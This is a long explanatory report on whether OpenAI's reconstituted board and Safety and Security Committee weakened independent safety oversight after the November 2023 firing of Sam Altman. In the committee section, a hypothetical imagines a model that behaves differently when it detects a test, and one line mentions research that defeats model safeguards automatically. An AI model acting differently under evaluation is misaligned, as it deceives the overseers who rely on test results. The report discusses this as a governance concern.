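# Did OpenAI's reconstituted board after November 2023 weaken independent safety oversight?

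## Who has sat on OpenAI's board since November 2023, and how independent are they?

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this needed, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion, but the nonprofit's board kept final control, and its directors had a legal duty to the mission, not to investors.

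On 17 November 2023 that board fired Altman, the chief executive. Within a week it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. People have since argued over whether oversight of the safety of OpenAI's models has become more or less independent under later boards. Critics say that business figures friendly to management and investors replaced the directors who cared most about safety. OpenAI points to a larger board on which it counts everyone but Altman as independent.

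The charity still controls the company under a new legal structure. In October 2025, a recapitalization turned its subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The charity was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone holds special voting rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. It also received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The directors therefore govern a charity whose wealth depends on the value of the company they supervise.

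### What independent oversight requires

In corporate governance, an independent director is not an employee or manager of the company and has no ties likely to compromise their judgment. A board made up entirely of independent directors can still oversee safety badly. Five conditions matter, and a board can meet some but not others.

1. Independence, both from the managers whom the board supervises and from the investors who gain from fast growth. The two can come apart: a director who owes the chief executive nothing may still have a career or a fortune riding on the industry's expansion.
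2. Information. Directors cannot question a risk that nobody has told them about.
3. Expertise, enough to tell a sound safety argument from a weak one without relying on the staff who wrote it.
4. Legal power to delay a release, demand changes or dismiss an executive.
5. The will to use that power when doing so is expensive and unpopular.

A board's membership most directly affects its independence and expertise. The events of November 2023 also showed that a board's legal power can achieve little once staff refuse to accept its use.

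### The firing and the bargain over a new board

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a research post at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Three more outsiders had left earlier that year, and the remaining directors had failed to agree on successors. These vacancies complicate any comparison with later boards, because the four votes that removed Altman would not have been a majority on a full board of nine.

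D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner formed a majority of the six-member board. A majority could dismiss the chief executive, remove a fellow director and fill vacancies without consulting investors, and the four used that power to dismiss Altman. Their public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Former directors later testified that the cause was a pattern of behavior related to honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Microsoft had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a director should have contacted the company's largest investor first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

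The decision held for less than a week. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reports that Brockman quit in protest and that Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman. The board then replaced her, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Nadella meanwhile tried to hire Altman and Brockman for Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to hold out, but they might soon have had no company to oversee if the employees had left.

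The new board came out of a negotiation that is now partly public. On 21 November Altman was discussing possible directors by text message with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its technology chief Kevin Scott. GeekWire described the thread after an unredacted version came out at the trial. The group considered more than a dozen candidates, most of them current or former company executives and none of them a specialist in AI safety. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a seat. Smith thought Summers was too risky because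 he was "so mercurial". Altman wrote that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could too. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

McCauley, Sutskever and Toner then left the board, and the three-man slate took over. Neither Altman nor Microsoft chose it alone. The existing directors, including D'Angelo, had to agree, and Altman's tone about Summers suggests he accepted him reluctantly, as a concession. Altman also stayed off the board and accepted an inquiry into the events behind his dismissal. Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, while Musk's lawyers took the thread as evidence of how much influence Microsoft had without any formal role. These accounts can both be true. The messages show that Altman consulted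 OpenAI's largest investor about who should supervise him, when he had the staff behind him and the directors had very little left to bargain with.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board came from a safety background. Nadella testified that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up. One of the people he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, joined the board four months after his suggestion.

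### Joiners and leavers

| Date | Change | Background of those joining | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Altman and Brockman leave | | 4 |
| Late November 2023 | Taylor (chair) and Summers join; McCauley, Sutskever and Toner leave | Taylor: software executive, co-founder of the AI startup Sierra. Summers: economist, former Treasury secretary and Harvard president | 3 |
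| 8 March 2024 | Altman returns; Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join | Desmond-Hellmann: physician, drug developer, former Gates Foundation chief. Seligman: lawyer, former general counsel of Sony. Simo: chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command | 8 |
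| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, researcher on AI safety and robustness | 9 |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, senior managing director at the asset manager BlackRock | 10 |
| Between May and October 2025 | Simo leaves the board for an executive post at OpenAI | | 9 |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers resigns | | 8 |
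| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Vélez: founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank. Vince: chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI alignment researcher, adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 11 |

As of December 2026, the board consists of Taylor, Altman, Christiano, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez and Vince. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo remains. Most directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) notes that this overlap worries AI watchdog groups.

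OpenAI's reasons for choosing its early directors had little to do with AI. OpenAI (2024) said the three women who joined in March 2024 had experience leading global organizations and handling complex regulation. Summers brought close connections to Wall Street and Washington, according to *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025). He left after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, not because of how OpenAI was run. The directors also came from a rather narrow pool. Of the seven in March 2024, Taylor, D'Angelo and Simo had held senior jobs at Facebook, and Desmond-Hellmann had served on its board.

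By the ordinary definition, this group is much more independent than the old one. Half of the directors in November 2023 worked for OpenAI; since March 2024 only Altman has. But the definition is better at identifying employees than directors with outside interests. Sierra, Taylor's company, sells customer-service agents that run partly on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora operates an app through which people use chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, and OpenAI (2025) said it wanted his advice on building infrastructure for AI. McKay, in *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, connected the appointment to the company's push for data centers and energy. When Kolter, the first safety researcher to join, was appointed, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security startup, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch,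 as OpenAI (2024) disclosed. These ties do not make any director beholden to Altman, but they do mean that several directors have outside interests that benefit when AI spreads quickly, and it is hard to find one whose outside interests would gain from a delay.

Simo's case is more awkward because, for some time before her appointment was announced, she was presumably discussing employment under Altman while responsible for supervising him. In May 2025, while she was still a director, Altman announced that she would become OpenAI's chief executive of applications, reporting to him. OpenAI (2025) quoted his message to staff, which cited her year on the board among her qualifications. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything she did as a director, and she left the board, so it still had only one manager. She did not stay long in the post. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps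 down from OpenAI’s number two job* reported that she moved to a part-time advisory role after a chronic illness worsened.

The July 2026 appointments of Vélez and Vince suggest closer ties to investors than to management. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the month before, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest governance signal yet that a listing was coming. The OpenAI Foundation stressed their philanthropy and their experience of running institutions through technological change. Vince had also been chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which gave him experience of refusing profitable business, though in finance. Vélez once worked at the bank too, and Ogunlesi was formerly its lead director. Dina's explanation and the Foundation's can both be true, because a board preparing for public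 shareholders needs people who understand audits and disclosure. But two more seats went to people with no record of work on AI risk.

### The argument over Paul Nakasone

Nakasone's appointment in June 2024 drew more public anger than any other. Until four months earlier, he had run the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. OpenAI justified the appointment on security grounds. Foreign governments have strong reasons to steal the files that make up an advanced model, and anyone who obtains them can remove the developer's safeguards. Nakasone had also led Cyber Command, and few people know more about such attacks. He immediately joined the board's Safety and Security Committee.

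Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance programs in 2013, told the public never to trust OpenAI or its products again. Others pointed to ChatGPT's huge store of users' private conversations and to Nakasone's record. In December 2023, he had confirmed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the NSA bought records of Americans' internet use from commercial brokers without warrants. OpenAI had also dropped a blanket ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. A year after Nakasone arrived, the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

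Critics of surveillance have grounds to think that Nakasone made OpenAI as a whole less independent of the state, which is a reasonable worry if the government is to be both its customer and its regulator. No evidence has emerged that he gave the government access to users' data or was involved in the contract. The objection is serious, but it concerns a different danger from the one behind the events of 2023. Nakasone has no known dependence on Altman or on OpenAI's investors, and he added expertise on theft and intrusion that the old board lacked, but he could not supply knowledge of whether a model itself might deceive its developers or escape their control.

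### Microsoft's observer seat

When OpenAI confirmed the three-man board on 29 November 2023, it also gave Microsoft a board observer, who could attend meetings and read board papers but not vote. This addressed Microsoft's complaint that OpenAI, its largest AI investment, had removed the chief executive on 17 November without consulting Microsoft. It also allowed OpenAI's biggest investor to listen while directors discussed matters such as whether to hold back a profitable product.

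Competition authorities in the UK, US and EU were already looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether it amounted to a merger, and in January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened a study of large technology companies' investments in AI firms. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024 with immediate effect. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made enough progress for the role to be unnecessary, and did not blame the regulators. Press reports had expected Apple to take a similar seat, but OpenAI said it would have no observers and would brief partners and investors at regular meetings instead.

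The end of Microsoft's board seat restored some privacy to the boardroom, which has some value because directors can speak more freely about delaying a launch when the investor who would lose money is out of the room. It did not change the voting, because the seat carried no vote. Microsoft also kept its investment, its commercial agreements and its role as a supplier of computing power, and the recapitalization later left it with a slightly larger shareholding than the charity's. The British authority closed its inquiry in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft's most consequential known involvement in the board's composition, the text messages of 21 November, happened before it had a seat.

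### Did business figures displace safety specialists?

Counting the board's safety specialists partly tests the charge. A safety specialist here means someone outside OpenAI's management whose main work is research or policy on AI and its risks. Toner clearly fits. McCauley is borderline because she came from the technology business but also worked at RAND, so the first row gives a range.

| Date | Directors | OpenAI managers | Safety specialists | Business, finance and corporate law | Government, medicine and charity |
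|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023, before the firing | 6 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| October 2025 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| December 2026 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The charge is correct for the spring of 2024. Both outside directors with any claim to specialist knowledge had left, and so had Sutskever, who is counted above as a manager but also co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people. For the five months until Kolter joined, nobody on the board had made a career of working on that problem.

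By December 2026 the number of specialists on the board had recovered, but their voting power had not. They held two of eleven votes, compared with one or two of six before the firing. In 2023 Toner, McCauley and Sutskever needed one more director to dismiss the chief executive. Kolter and Christiano would need four more, and the other directors are bankers, executives, a lawyer, a physician and a general.

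The present board probably has more expertise than the old one. Toner's field was policy. Kolter's research group showed in 2023 how to defeat the safeguards of language models automatically. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would sit only on its board, with observer status at OpenAI Group, and that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His past employment at OpenAI is a tie of sorts, but his writing suggests independence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss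 of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

Directors' backgrounds are an uncertain guide to whether they meet the fifth condition, will. D'Angelo, a technology executive, voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and kept his seat afterward. Sutskever, who knew more about the technical dangers than anyone else on that board, cast the same vote but said within days that he regretted it.

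## Did the review that cleared Altman restore accountability or remove it?

The departing directors gave up their seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the investigative journalist Ronan Farrow said that they had agreed to leave on the condition that there be an outside inquiry into his dismissal. Since the staff had refused to accept the firing, the inquiry was the best remaining way to make Altman answer for whatever had made the directors distrust him.

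### What WilmerHale found and what OpenAI published

The new board set up a special committee, chaired by Taylor and Summers, both of whom Altman had proposed as directors. On 8 December 2023 it hired the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with executives, members of the old board and that board's advisers. They briefed the committee several times. When the work ended in March 2024, OpenAI summarized it in a short press release.

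The findings support the old board on more points than talk of Altman's "clearing" suggests. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement, which called Altman not consistently candid, accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But it also found that they had rushed, given key stakeholders no notice and Altman no chance to respond, made no full inquiry, and failed to foresee that the firing would destabilize the company. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the statement's claim of "a deliberative review process", quoted by the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen.

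WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a low bar, because hardly anything obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. Even one who had misled his directors for years might meet it. OpenAI did not disclose whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the board. On the day the summary came out, Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

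OpenAI's directors have since relied most on the finding about safety. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. That could be true without addressing the old directors' complaint. A board may not object to any particular model and still want to replace a chief executive because it cannot believe what he says about how the company checks its models.

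The committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's rehiring, and Taylor announced that the board's conclusion was unanimous. Three new directors joined the same day, so the board that reached this conclusion apparently consisted of D'Angelo and the two men who had supervised the review.

### The reforms of March 2024

OpenAI announced governance changes along with the findings. All of them could help with safety, though OpenAI designed none of them specifically for it.

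- OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Directors who know where an executive's money is can discount his advice or keep him out of a decision. Brockman, for example, testified in 2026 that he had stayed out of decisions on OpenAI's deal with the chip startup Cerebras, in which he owned a stake. Altman has a stake in Cerebras too, and a significant one in the fusion company Helion, which also does business with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.
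- An anonymous whistleblower hotline opened to all employees and contractors. This reform bears most directly on safety, because it could give the board information that does not pass through management. OpenAI did not specify whether directors or managers would read the reports.
- The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines. Such rules usually settle how often directors meet, what managers must report to them and how they assess the chief executive.
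- It created more committees, including one on mission and strategy. A committee has time for questions that a full board would pass over, but OpenAI did not announce one for safety until May.

The old board would have benefited from the hotline, because McCauley learned of one safety lapse from an employee who was willing to approach her in person. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker account by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which the employee pulled her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board.

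### The former directors' case and the reply

McCauley and Toner stood by Altman's dismissal in The Economist on 26 May 2024, citing what senior leaders at OpenAI had told them, as Business Insider reported. They wrote that his long-standing patterns of behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They argued that OpenAI had given its board unusual powers so that it could put the mission ahead of profit, but that the arrangement had failed once the board tried to use those powers. They concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments would have to regulate AI companies.

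Toner gave more detail that week on a podcast, The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). By her account, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that after she published a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

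The complaint about safety processes is the most serious of these for safety, because directors who get false answers about those processes cannot know whether a check has taken place. Toner gave no example in the interview that an outsider could verify. The complaint about ChatGPT matters less, since a board need not approve every product and few people at OpenAI expected this one to become a sensation.

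In a reply in The Economist on 30 May, Taylor and Summers did not accept the former directors' account of events. They wrote that their first step on joining the board had been to commission an outside review, and that the lawyers had interviewed McCauley and Toner for it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they relied on the review's finding that worries about the pace of AI development had not caused the dismissal. They also wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in their six months of working with him, a phrase quoted in the headline of Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

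The reply answers only part of the charge. McCauley and Toner had complained mainly that Altman misled them, and WilmerHale's finding of a loss of trust is consistent with that. Taylor and Summers's own experience of him is only weak evidence that the new board was better informed than the old one, because directors rarely notice what a chief executive leaves out until they hear it from somebody else, as McCauley did about India. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, was not sure that Taylor and Summers had written in good faith. He thought the old directors had shown good faith by taking Altman back when the alternative was the company's collapse.

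### The report that nobody wrote

Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, which Semafor summarized in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), drew on interviews with more than a hundred people. They found that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and never put them in a written report. Farrow told The Verge that the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had led to published reports of hundreds of pages, and that many legal experts he consulted found the lack of one here extraordinary.

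The two journalists also asked who had heard the briefings besides Taylor and Summers. Altman believed that every director who joined after his return had heard them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The source is anonymous, and Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed, so it is still unclear who heard them. But some board members told the journalists that doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation", which suggests they may not have been satisfied with the first. Eight of today's eleven directors joined on the day OpenAI announced the findings or later. Since Summers resigned, Taylor is the only remaining director who certainly heard the findings in full.

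The lawyers and the directors have a reasonable defense, including decent reasons for keeping the findings from Musk, but it does not explain why any new director should have had to do without a briefing. OpenAI is a private company and did not owe the public a report, whereas Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals. Lawyers often report orally when a client faces litigation, because an opponent may obtain anything in writing, and Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the announcement. OpenAI also said that the committee gave WilmerHale all the resources and authority it needed, and that the firm examined issues it had identified itself as well as those raised with the old board.

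Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was much harsher. He took the article to show that the investigators considered only narrow claims of possible crimes and looked for a way to acquit Altman, and he called the investigation "mostly fake". That goes somewhat beyond the known evidence, since a pure whitewash would probably not have found that the old board described its reasons accurately. But only OpenAI vouches for the breadth of the inquiry, and outsiders can't check it because there is no report. Farrow pointed out that shareholders could demand the underlying documents under Delaware law if the company goes public. They would have less to read, though, because the findings were delivered orally.

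### The trial testimony and the verdict

Musk's lawsuit reached trial in April 2026, and sworn testimony revealed some of what OpenAI had left out of its summary. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns (Click2Houston, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had been thinking about these concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government). He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). In giving this reason for changing sides, he did not withdraw anything in the memo.

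McCauley's testimony bore most directly on oversight. When she joined the board in 2018, she believed its structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had come to question whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

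Murati gave a specific example, which Toner's interview had lacked. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked if she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and her account concerns a single exchange, but she was in charge of OpenAI's technology at the time and said under oath that Altman misinformed her about a safety check. If she is right, WilmerHale's distinction between a loss of trust and a concern about safety is much less reassuring than Taylor and Summers made it sound.

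Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Like WilmerHale, he described a breakdown of trust. Taylor testified the same day, but according to DW, his reported testimony concerned a takeover bid from a consortium led by Musk's company xAI, not the review he had supervised. Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of it. He joined the board nine months after the firing, so he could not say whether Altman had misled the earlier directors.

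On 18 May 2026, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. He had also wanted Altman off the board, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) noted, but the court did not need to consider that once the claims failed. It did not decide whether Altman had misled the old board or whether later boards supervised him properly. The trial testimony is evidence about the board's oversight, but the verdict is not.

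### Can a board still fire Altman?

Altman used to cite the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said that no one person should be trusted with this technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later. In March 2024, after his return, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still did not want total control of the company. He also conceded that the board's legal power to fire him had not quite worked in practice, which he called a governance failure.

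At trial, Altman returned to the principle that no single person should control artificial general intelligence, which he testified the founders had agreed on (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He was explaining why he had resisted Musk's demands in 2017, not addressing whether directors should be able to remove him now. So he has held to the principle throughout, but since his return he has said less in support of the board as the means of enforcing it. His answers on personal integrity have also wavered. When Farrow and Marantz asked whether running an AI company required more integrity than other jobs, he replied that many businesses could have a huge impact on society, and only later sent a statement saying yes.

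The New Yorker reported that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the agreement, though Altman disputed that he had offered it in exchange for the job. The board was rightly alarmed to learn of it, because it gave two executives who worked under Altman a say in his removal that belonged to the directors.

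The events of November 2023 may show either that the board could never really use its power to dismiss Altman, or that four directors used it badly and three of them lost their seats for it. There is plenty of evidence that they used it badly. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that everyone was at the mercy of four directors who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. Even people who think Altman deserved to be fired agree that the board handled it badly. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that either the directors had a duty to fire him or they are lying about what happened, but he still called the execution botched. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that the old board had handled its strategy poorly and that its lack of transparency had helped Altman win over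 investors.

A slower, more open process would have had its own risks. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence, and he was so afraid of Altman that he sent them as disappearing messages. A formal hearing would have given Altman time to organize, which he did very well even without notice. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

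Better preparation might have won over Microsoft and some of the staff, but it could not have removed the employees' financial interest in keeping the company intact under a chief executive whom investors wanted. The episode therefore gives some support to both readings, because the directors made their task harder than it had to be, but even a competent board would have needed the support of people who stood to lose money.

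The present board would have some advantages if it tried to dismiss Altman. Investors know and trust many of its members, and a dismissal by Taylor, who publicly backed Altman, would be hard to describe as a plot by people hostile to the company. But Taylor would then have to explain either what had changed since March 2024 or what WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate the earlier complaints about Altman's candor, had told him at the time. A director who joined later and was weighing a new complaint could learn more about the old ones from The New Yorker and the trial record than from any report by WilmerHale.

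## What can the Safety and Security Committee do, and who controls it?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gives OpenAI's directors a less drastic way to stop an unsafe product than firing the chief executive. The board set it up on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people, had resigned, and Leike had accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team, as TIME recounted.

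### From advice to approval

At first the committee could only advise. OpenAI gave it 90 days to examine the company's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members were Taylor, who chaired it, Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, and some of them ran the processes under review.

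In September 2024 Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Kolter, who had joined the board the month before, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. That phrase left it unclear whether the four could delay a release without the other directors. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI had not published the resolution two years later.

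In October 2025, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for commitments, several of them about the committee. They oversee charities in their states, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. That may be true of the powers, but before the agreements, the board could have removed them without telling anyone.

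| Stage | Members | Powers | Where the powers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman, five employees; Nakasone from June, Kolter from August | Recommendations to the full board | Board decision |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Briefings on major releases; with the full board, delaying a release | Unpublished board resolution |
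| October 2025 | The same four; Christiano from September 2026 | Approval of the for-profit's safety and security actions; requiring safeguards or halting a release | The same resolution, commitments to two states, and a contract between charity and company |

Altman's departure from the committee removed its most obvious conflict of interest, but critics point out that every member is still an OpenAI director. Because the board chooses the members from among its own directors, Toner and McCauley's objection to self-governance still applies. Members may also have business ties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that campaigners published in October 2026, D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California.

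### The California memorandum

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the charity has 28 numbered clauses, of which four matter most for safety.

Clause 8 allows OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors normally consider shareholders' interests too. Directors can therefore vote to delay a model without arguing that the delay will benefit investors, but they would break the rule if they voted to release it because a rival was winning customers. The rule is part of the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is more than a promise to a regulator.

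A breach would be hard to prove, though, because the mission can also justify commercial decisions. OpenAI's charter, which the company must use as its guide to the mission, states that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society. A director could sincerely believe that losing ground to a less careful competitor would be bad for humanity, and so vote the same way an investor would.

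Clause 9 keeps the committee within the charity and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The right must be consistent with practice before the recapitalization, which few outsiders know about. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution is public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at AI policy nonprofits, pointed out that OpenAI had never explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that the committee was responsible for safety oversight and that their dismissal bore directly on it. Without the documents or an explanation from OpenAI, an outsider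 can't tell whether the committee has any say over such a dismissal.

Clause 10 keeps the committee's chair, Kolter, off OpenAI Group's board but lets him attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. But if managers don't tell the company's board about a skipped review, as McCauley said happened with the early release in India, Kolter won't learn of it through this clause either. Clause 13 could help, because it lets the charity use the company's staff, research and models free of charge, and the charity's board makes the final decision on how much the charity reasonably needs. The committee could use this to hire investigators or run its own tests. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

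The committee's strongest power is in clause 11, which lets it require safeguards or halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards a model needs. Without clause 11, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the thresholds permitted release.

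The committee itself has weaker protection. The charity must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need his consent. Kolter had to be chair on the day of the recapitalization, but the charity's board may replace him with any other director who is not on the company's board.

### If the committee and the company disagree

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that falls below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A competitor has just released a better one, and OpenAI Group wants to ship within a week. The committee is concerned about a test result, perhaps one suggesting that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and votes to hold the model back.

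On paper, the committee prevails over the company, because the passing grade does not matter under clause 11 and the company has agreed by contract not to go ahead without approval. If the company's board takes up the dispute, its directors must disregard lost revenue. The memorandum does not settle whether the charity's full board can overrule its own committee.

If the company shipped anyway, the charity could sue it for breach of contract or remove its directors. But nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing a company they run or removing themselves from its board.

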